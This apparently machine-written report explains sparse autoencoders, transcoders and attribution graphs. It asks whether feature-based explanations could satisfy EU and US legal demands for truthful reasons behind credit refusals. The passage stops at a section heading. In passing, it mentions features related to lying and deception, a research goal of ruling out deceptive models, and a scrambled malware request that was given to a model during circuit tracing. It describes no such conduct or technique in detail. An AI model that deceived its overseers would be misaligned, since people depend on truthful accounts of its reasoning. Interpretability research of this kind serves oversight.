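# How far sparse autoencoder features can explain a language model's answers to complex queries

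## What a feature-based explanation of a model's answer consists of

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into parts that people can name, called features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active where a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and another that is active on computer code with security holes. A feature-based explanation of an answer describes which features were active while the model produced the answer, what they stand for, and how they led to the model's words.

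Someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer can also ask it, but the reply is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer. An explanation based on the model's internal activity avoids that problem, but it is only as good as the features, their names and the experiments that connect them to the output. Researchers have built some convincing explanations of this kind for short factual prompts, though it is much less clear whether the approach works for complicated questions.

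### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and writes its reply one token at a time. It converts each token into a list of numbers, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list into a score for every token that could come next. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

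In each layer, the attention part moves information between token positions, so a city named early in a sentence can affect a word several places later. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part processes the information within each position, using many neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear rule to the result, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative.

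The attention and MLP parts both add their output to the token's existing list (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). An activation deep in the model is therefore the token's original list plus everything these parts have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, we can ask how much each term contributed.

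### Why single neurons are hard to read

We mostly can't understand a model by finding out what each of its neurons detects, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We learn very little about a prompt or the model's answer from knowing that this neuron fired.

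The leading explanation for why neurons behave like this is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a combination of many neurons. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three features with three directions if only one feature is active at a time, because a point's position then shows which one is active. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be almost at right angles to one another. Superposition works because most features are absent from most tokens. Few texts concern the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, so its direction can overlap slightly with many others and cause little interference.

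Bricken and colleagues tried to build a model without superposition by training models in which very few neurons fire at once, down to a single neuron. Individual neurons still responded to more than one topic. Their toy calculation shows why. Suppose that one neuron has to help predict the next token, and that four different patterns in the text each call for a different token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one pattern, and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two. Bricken and colleagues then stopped trying to prevent superposition through model design and used SAEs to separate the features after training.

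### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An SAE takes in an activation, describes it as a short list of active features, and tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Write x for the activation, z for the list of feature strengths and x̂ for the rebuilt activation. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the two steps are:

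z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc is a table of weights with one row for each feature. Multiplying a row by the activation x gives a score for how well x fits what that feature detects. The feature's number in b_enc shifts the score up or down, acting as a threshold, and f, in the simplest version, replaces negative scores with zero. The result is the feature's strength. In the second step, the SAE multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by the feature's strength, adds the results together, and adds a constant list of numbers, b_dec. The full set of learned features is called the dictionary.

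During training the SAE adjusts its weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, an SAE could rebuild its input well without separating the concepts in it, because it has more features than it needs. Raising λ reduces the number of active features but makes the rebuilt version less accurate, and if λ is too low, too many features are active for a person to interpret the result. The language model does not change while the SAE is trained. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for, and L has no term that rewards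 features for making sense to a person.

An example with two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be x = (2.0, 1.1). Let the dictionary contain a feature with direction (1, 0) and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), let both have strength 1, and leave out the constant. Then

x̂ = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

The error is (0.4, 0.3), and its squared length is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The activation's squared length is 4.0 + 1.21 = 5.21, so the two features leave 4.8% of it unexplained.

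Training leaves an error here because an exact reconstruction would have a higher loss. Strengths of 1.175 and 1.375 would rebuild x exactly, but they add up to 2.55 instead of 2. With λ = 0.5, the exact version has a loss of 0.5 × 2.55 = 1.275, while the version with the error has a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25. The penalty therefore trades some accuracy for a simpler description. Some newer kinds of SAE drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly, which avoids this shrinking of the strengths, though an error remains in practice.

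Real dictionaries are far larger. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. All three explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations (the variation around their average). So the features may fail to capture up to about a third of the variance, several times the share in the toy example, and an explanation written in terms of the features leaves that part out.

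### Why tracing steps needs transcoders

An SAE describes a model's state at one place. Explaining an answer also requires showing how one state led to the next, and an SAE helps little with that. At least one MLP layer lies between a feature in an early layer and the later-layer feature it seems to lead to. An SAE feature is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own non-linear rule, so tracing the influence neuron by neuron quickly becomes intractable.

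One can instead change the early feature on a given prompt and observe the later one, but the result applies only to that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an early feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input may show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether it stays off on some inputs where the Polish surname feature is active.

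Their remedy is the transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. It uses the same two equations, but an SAE is trained to reproduce its own input x, while a transcoder takes the input x of an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce that layer's output, MLP(x). A trained transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP layer, with sparse features in place of neurons. The direct influence of one feature on a later one at the same token is then the earlier feature's activation on this prompt multiplied by a fixed connection strength, which one can read from the weights.

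Transcoder features do not seem harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of the open model Pythia-410M, and judged each without knowing where it came from. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The sample was small, and the researchers judged the features themselves.

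*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as before, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The paper uses this design because it makes the resulting diagrams much simpler. A trained CLT can be used to build a replacement model, which is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for CLT features and its attention parts unchanged.

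For a language model with 18 layers, the replacement model built on the largest CLT chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was strict because it left out trivial cases, using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, 50% agreement makes the replacement a rough copy. To study a single prompt, researchers therefore add the missing part of each layer's output back in as "error nodes", which have no meaning attached. This guarantees that the output matches the original's exactly, but the steps inside can still differ.

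An attribution graph, built from this corrected replacement model, shows which features influenced which others and the output, for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens, and each arrow has a number giving the size of the influence. Pruning removes the weaker nodes and arrows because the full graph is too large to read.

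*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper, gives the best-known example. It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, and these, together with features for the word "capital", led to features that promote the output "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues treat such a graph as a hypothesis about the original model, which they then have to test on that model.

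These methods developed quickly. Until 2023, most of the work on language models concerned single neurons. Researchers at OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. In autumn 2023, two groups reported that SAEs gave more readable units in small models. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on 4,096 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The other report, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), ends with a goal it credits to earlier work, a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. Nobody has come near such a list. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, both production models, while other groups applied it to the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Transcoders came into use for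 tracing in the same year. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku followed in March 2025, built on a CLT with 30 million features.

### Active, meaningful, causal

Suppose an auditor writes, "A Texas feature fired, so the model identified the state before it named the capital." That sentence contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A feature's activation strength is a measurement that anyone with the same model, dictionary and prompt can reproduce. But knowing that a feature was active tells us very little by itself, because the feature is a numbered direction in one particular dictionary.

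The label "Texas" is an interpretation of the feature. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, treats a concept as something stated in words and calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. That correspondence has to be checked. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to find out what a feature represents, which are collecting the inputs on which it is most active and intervening with its direction to see what changes. Templeton and colleagues ask for both kinds of evidence. The concept should reliably be present when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and changing the feature should have a fitting effect on behaviour. The strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, but at weaker levels even this feature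 also responds to other bridges and tourist attractions.

The claim that a feature contributed to the answer is causal, so supporting it takes an experiment on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues ran several on the Dallas prompt. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered Sacramento. These results are much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the answer changed as it would if the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step.

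The same prompt also shows that inferring a feature's effect from its activity can be badly wrong. One feature active just before the answer typically activates when "Austin" is the likely next token, but its effect is to make "Austin" less likely. The researchers suspect that features of this kind regulate the model's confidence, but they are not certain. One of the Texas features activates on text about law and government in Texas. Its label may be accurate, but the legal part has little to do with the feature's role here.

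Features with alarming names are especially easy to overinterpret. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, but warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. For example, such a feature may be active because the user has asked for a summary of a fraud trial. An auditor who finds it active has only a reason to investigate further.

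### Complex queries and the work of explaining them

A complex query is a prompt whose answer depends on several linked internal steps, on relations across a long text, or on a long chain of reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The Dallas prompt is a very simple example, with one hidden step between question and answer. Questions that matter to a bank, a hospital or a court usually have more. More typical examples are deciding whether a contract permits early termination, given that clause 40 alters a definition in clause 3, and making a credit assessment that takes several hundred tokens of reasoning.

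The most obvious difficulty with a feature-based explanation is its size. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features at each token position, so a ten-token prompt has about a thousand and a 10,000-token contract has about a million, not counting the connections between them. An attribution graph also covers only one output token, so a written chain of reasoning of 500 tokens would need 500 graphs. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the method works, a trained person usually has the overall picture of a single graph within one to two hours, and follow-up experiments take more time. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were mostly short.

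Making an explanation of this kind takes five operations:

1. Learn a dictionary. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect its activations and train an SAE or a transcoder on them. They choose the layers, the number of features and the strictness of the sparsity penalty, and these choices limit what any later explanation can mention.
2. Label the features. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common.
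3. Trace. For the prompt in question, the analyst computes which features influenced which others and the output, and groups and prunes the result until it is readable.
4. Intervene. The analyst switches features off in the original model, or changes their strength, and compares what follows with what the trace predicted.
5. Report. The analyst writes up the result for someone who will probably never open the graph.

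The last step can leave out a good deal. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own simplified diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Their readers were fellow researchers, who could check the interactive version. A regulator, or someone refused a bank loan, has only the report. What it needs to contain depends on what that reader is entitled to know and what they have to decide.

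## Settling what the explanation must show: the demands of regulators, courts and affected people

Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application and six months of account statements, and the model recommends refusal. The applicant can ask the bank for its reasons. If she doubts them, a data protection authority or a court can demand to see more. The bank's supervisor cares less about her case than about whether the bank has the model under control. If the model is general-purpose, the European Commission can examine the company that developed it.

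As of December 2026, several of the main EU and US rules on explaining a model's answers require the explanation to be true, but none requires evidence about the model's features. A bank that cannot see how its model reached an answer may struggle to show that its explanation is true.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets a person who is subject to an automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about how much information that is. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract.

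A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything beyond what it had already told her, and lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

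The company had given CK a score that showed very good credit standing, and said it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet the actual assessment rated her a bad risk even for €10 a month. The Vienna court that heard her next appeal saw clear signs that the company's information did not match the facts. It asked the Court of Justice whether a person has any right to check such information, because otherwise a company could simply provide false information.

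The Vienna court had also appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The company was also to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

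The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's non-binding press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the company used them.

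The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, a company might write that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for a year longer. The national court decides whether that is enough. The Court's reasoning starts from Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to contest an automated decision and to express their point of view on it. They cannot do either properly if they do not know the reasons for the decision.

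The Court held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand it to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person gets to see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow an Austrian provision that excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

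CK and the authority can therefore receive different documents. CK is entitled to a short explanation that she can use. Article 58 of the GDPR empowers the authority to obtain all information necessary for its tasks, including the formula and the other customers' scores. An attribution graph would almost certainly fail as an explanation for CK, for the same reason as the formula, but it could help an authority's expert check whether the short explanation is true.

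The word "actually" in the ruling matters most for language models, because a plausible set of reasons that fits the refusal is not enough if the system reached the refusal in some other way. This requirement is close to what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the steps the model takes, beyond matching its output. But the ruling leaves open how detailed the account of those steps must be. Dun & Bradstreet's score came from a formula that gave each factor a weight, whereas a language model has no line in its code that gives income a weight. A court could accept an explanation of how changing the inputs would change the outcome ("with a higher income the model would have recommended approval"), which a bank can produce by running the model again with changed data. A court could also decide that the "procedure" includes what happened inside the model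 between input and outcome. The judgment gives more support to the simpler reading, because the Court itself suggested an explanation of that kind.

The right clearly covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. A lender therefore does not necessarily avoid the rule by having a person sign the refusal, but the right may not apply if a loan officer really weighs the model's recommendation against other evidence. The February 2025 judgment interprets the GDPR as it stood then, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22.

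### The AI Act and the date of Article 86

The EU's *AI Act* fills part of this gap. Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right can cover decisions that are only partly automated, such as a loan officer's decision that relies on a model's recommendation. The decision must rest on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in the Act's Annex III, and it must significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

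The person makes her request to the deployer, which in the example is the bank, not the company that built the model. The bank has to explain its decision, including how much the model's output influenced it. An explanation in roughly the right form would be "The model recommended refusal because of two missed payments, and our loan officer followed the recommendation." The article's wording doesn't require the bank to describe what happened inside the model.

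It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). It kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only certain obligations and categories of system, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

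Article 86 does not seem to have been postponed. The Commission's proposal, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), deferred Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to a law-firm briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), all remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the Omnibus had postponed them. On that basis, Article 86 has applied since that date.

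But the Omnibus probably delayed the practical effect of Article 86 to December 2027, without changing the article's own date. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, determines which systems are high-risk. If Article 6 does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, a credit-scoring system probably can't be high-risk in the legal sense before then. One could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers to the Annex III list, which exists, but this argument seems weaker because Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. Until a court or an amendment settles the point, a refused applicant has a much safer claim under the GDPR.

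Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use that they give deployers must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. This matters for language models because a bank that uses another company's model usually sees only the text it produces, and cannot say much about how the model works without the provider's help. But Article 13 leaves the provider a lot of room in choosing the method. Because it is in Section 2 of Chapter III, it also does not apply to the systems in Annex III until December 2027.

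Article 92 is the provision that comes closest to covering evidence from inside a model. It applies to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use it to evaluate such a model, either to investigate systemic risks or to check whether the provider complies with the Act when documents alone are insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code.

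That phrase is probably broad enough for an expert to ask for a model's activations, or for a feature dictionary that the developer has already trained. The Act mentions neither, and it does not oblige developers to train dictionaries for the Commission to inspect. The power concerns the model as a whole, so an applicant cannot use it to find out why a bank rejected her application.

### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

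The US requirement that lenders give reasons is much older and more concrete. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Lenders usually do this in an adverse action notice. Law360's *3 Ways To Limit Risks Of Black Box AI In Financial Services* lists these notices among the explainability requirements that AI can trigger.

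Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the specific principal reasons. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the lender must have actually considered the reasons it gives, and it may not leave out a principal reason. More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

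US law therefore requires less than the EU Court suggested in one respect, because the creditor need not tell the applicant what would have changed the result. It is at least as strict about accuracy, since the notice must give the actual reasons even when the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

The commentary also describes a way to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Take an invented applicant:

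| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of employment | 18 | 22 | 4 |

The notice would name existing debts and income. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

A language model that reads account statements and writes a recommendation does not assign points to each fact as a scorecard does. The lender needs another way to find out which facts mattered, and has no scorecard result to check the findings against. A feature-based explanation might help, but the name of a feature would not usually serve as a reason. If a feature labelled "financial distress" contributed to the refusal, the applicant still needs to know which facts in her file activated it, such as two missed payments in March.

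A complex model does not excuse a lender from this duty either. RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a commercial vendor's guide, cites a 2023 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular on this point, which addresses the need for specific and accurate reasons. Circulars are guidance that an agency can withdraw, but the duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B.

### What bank supervisors look for

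A supervisor deals with the bank over many years and many decisions. Until recently, the starting point for US banks was 2011 guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The three federal banking agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes how a bank can validate a model before and during its use, including by checking that the model's design makes sense and comparing its outputs with what later happened. A bank may also want "effective challenge", criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed.

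This guidance mentions interpretability once, saying that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for models whose theoretical construction is hard to assess. Both are optional, and the guidance does not define the measures. The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

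The guidance also excludes the models discussed here. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) introduced it to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which puts generative and agentic AI outside the guidance's scope because they are new and changing quickly. (Agentic systems take actions, such as starting a payment, as well as producing text.) Banks must still manage the risks of these systems under their own general policies.

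The OCC addressed these systems on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Under an executive order of October 2026, US agencies now use that term for what they previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary systems. Under the framework (OCC, 2026), controls could be stronger where a failure or misuse would have worse consequences, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

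The framework considers explainability when rating risk. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the test as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties such as adverse action notices. So even the examiner's assessment of explainability depends on the reasons owed to the customer. The framework's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the framework creates no new requirements.

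*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (Steptoe, 2026) also reports that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary between runs, or if updates to the model or its prompts change its behaviour. If the evidence is based on features, someone would also have to check after each model update whether the features in the dictionary still mean the same thing.

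US regulators are already asking banks whether they can track and audit what their AI agents decide, according to unnamed sources cited in the Reuters report *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (*Khaleej Times*, 2026). A good log of inputs, outputs and approvals might satisfy that request. It would show what an agent did and who allowed it, but the reasons for the agent's choice could remain unknown.

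Existing rules on model risk often assume that a bank can explain its models, which is difficult with the most complex ones, according to *Managing Explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The common techniques for explaining a model after the fact also have weaknesses, including unstable results. The paper suggests that regulators may have to accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, if banks assess the risks properly and add safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, it considers tighter limits, such as restricting complex AI to certain kinds of exposure.

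This is a realistic position for a supervisor, who can compensate for a poorly understood model with limits, monitoring and human review, but the refused applicant can't do the same. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, also wants to move away from academic analysis of models and favours explanations of language models that focus on decisions. Neither proposal would require a bank to look at features, though neither rules it out.

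### Explaining one decision and assessing a whole system

Applicants and supervisors need different things, which are easy to confuse because people call both an "explanation". Imagine that a bank's model refuses 10,000 applications in a year, and that the stated reasons are correct for 97% of them. A supervisor might find this acceptable, depending on the errors. But 300 people have received a false reason, and the bank's high average does not help them. CK likewise needed to know how the company had arrived at her own assessment, which she could not have learned from a study showing that its scores were accurate in general.

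The reverse mistake is to treat some well-explained decisions as evidence about the whole system. Suppose an attribution graph for one prompt shows convincingly that missed payments led to a refusal. Nationality might still affect other decisions, but only for applicants with a foreign address. To find out, a supervisor needs to test many applications chosen to reveal such a pattern. Features could help, for instance by showing which applications activate a feature related to nationality, but the supervisor would want to know how often the method misses something.

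The two kinds of evidence also require different access to the model. A bank can write to the applicant without access to the model's activations if it has a reliable way to identify the reasons for the decision. Feature analysis requires those activations, and the Federal Reserve guidance recognises that vendors may withhold even the underlying code and data from banks. The developer of a closed commercial model would therefore have to do the feature analysis itself or give an outside expert access. An authority relying on such evidence would have to ask who produced it and whether anyone else could repeat the work.

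The table below restates these demands as testable properties. Their legal basis varies and is firmest for truth and intelligibility. In the EU, an explanation may take the form of information about what would have changed the outcome, but a US notice doesn't have to include this. No rule discussed here gives an individual a right to a stable or repeatable explanation, but a supervisor could hardly rely on one that changed with each run or each analyst. None of these rules sets a numerical standard for how accurate an explanation must be.

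| Property | Where the demand comes from | The explanation fails the test if |
|---|---|---|
| True of this decision | The Court of Justice: the procedure "actually applied"; Regulation B: the reasons actually considered | the stated reasons played no part in the result, or describe a different calculation |
| Covers the main reasons | Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*: the main elements of the decision; Regulation B: the principal reasons | it omits a factor that mattered more than one it includes |
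| Includes what would have changed the outcome | The Court of Justice, as a form that may be enough for profiling | the data change in the way described and the model still refuses |
| Stable | Supervisors' concern with varying outputs, as Steptoe reports it | a second run, or a rewording that leaves the facts alone, gives the same result for different reasons |
| Repeatable by others | The Federal Reserve guidance on independent challenge; data protection authorities' power to obtain information | an independent expert with the same model, data and method finds different reasons |
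| Understandable | The GDPR's requirement of clear and plain language; Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* | the applicant cannot tell which facts to correct or dispute |

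## Choosing the feature dictionary and testing it against random ones

An expert who wants to check a bank's stated reasons against the model's features needs a feature dictionary, and there is no standard one. Whoever trains the dictionary chooses the layer, the number of features, the sparsity, the type of SAE and the training text. If another, equally reasonable dictionary would have produced different reasons, it is much less useful for an authority to repeat the bank's analysis with the bank's own dictionary and find the same features.

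### What each choice trades away

A dictionary for an early layer can't contain a concept that the model computes only in a later layer. Training a dictionary for every layer solves this problem, but each dictionary may then learn the same concept again as a separate feature, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) reduce the duplication, though Ameisen and colleagues say they require significant resources up front.

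A small dictionary leaves out concepts that a larger one captures. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the small language model GPT-2. The larger one had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". On text where that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% higher for the larger dictionary. Larger dictionaries also split concepts into finer pieces.

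The sparsity setting affects how reliably a feature tracks its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that detect a word's first letter in Google's public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. In dictionaries with few active features per token, these features were rarely active on words that didn't start with their letter, but they missed many that did. They were active on more words of both kinds in dictionaries with many active features per token.

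An SAE's architecture determines how it limits the number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on every token, so a comma gets as many as the key term in a contract. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens during training, so complicated tokens can have more active features. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, but as Leask and colleagues explain, its users can't set the number of active features directly and need compute-intensive trial runs to reach the number they want.

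An SAE is unlikely to learn features for material that is rare in its training text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, probably because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. A dictionary trained on web pages could have a milder version of this problem with six months of account statements.

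### Features that split, merge and go silent

When a dictionary grows, one broad feature often becomes several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features also became less general as the CLT grew.

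Splitting can be harmless if an analyst recognises that the pieces belong together. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, but say this takes a lot of work and probably loses information. The analyst also partly decides what counts as a unit in the finished diagram. Twelve applicants refused for the same reason could have twelve different sets of active features, and someone would have to decide that these amount to one reason.

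Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one, which is sparser. Leask and colleagues tested for this by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. It split an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given such parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the features are not simply sums of smaller ones.

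Absorption is more dangerous for an explanation because a feature fails to activate where its concept is present. The sparsity penalty causes this. For example, let "starts with S" and "short" be two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and let the word "short" contain both. A dictionary with one feature for each direction rebuilds the word with a total strength of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the word alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, provided that the "starts with S" feature stays off.

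Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. A feature that seemed to detect words starting with S was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was still using the first-letter information, even though the feature that seemed to detect it was inactive. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

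An auditor can't conclude that a concept played no part just because its feature is inactive. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for foreign nationality and another for Polish passports, and the passport feature has absorbed the nationality feature's role in Polish cases. The nationality feature might then stay off for a Polish applicant's file, and a bank that checked only that feature would wrongly report that nationality had no influence.

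### Testing dictionaries on features that researchers planted

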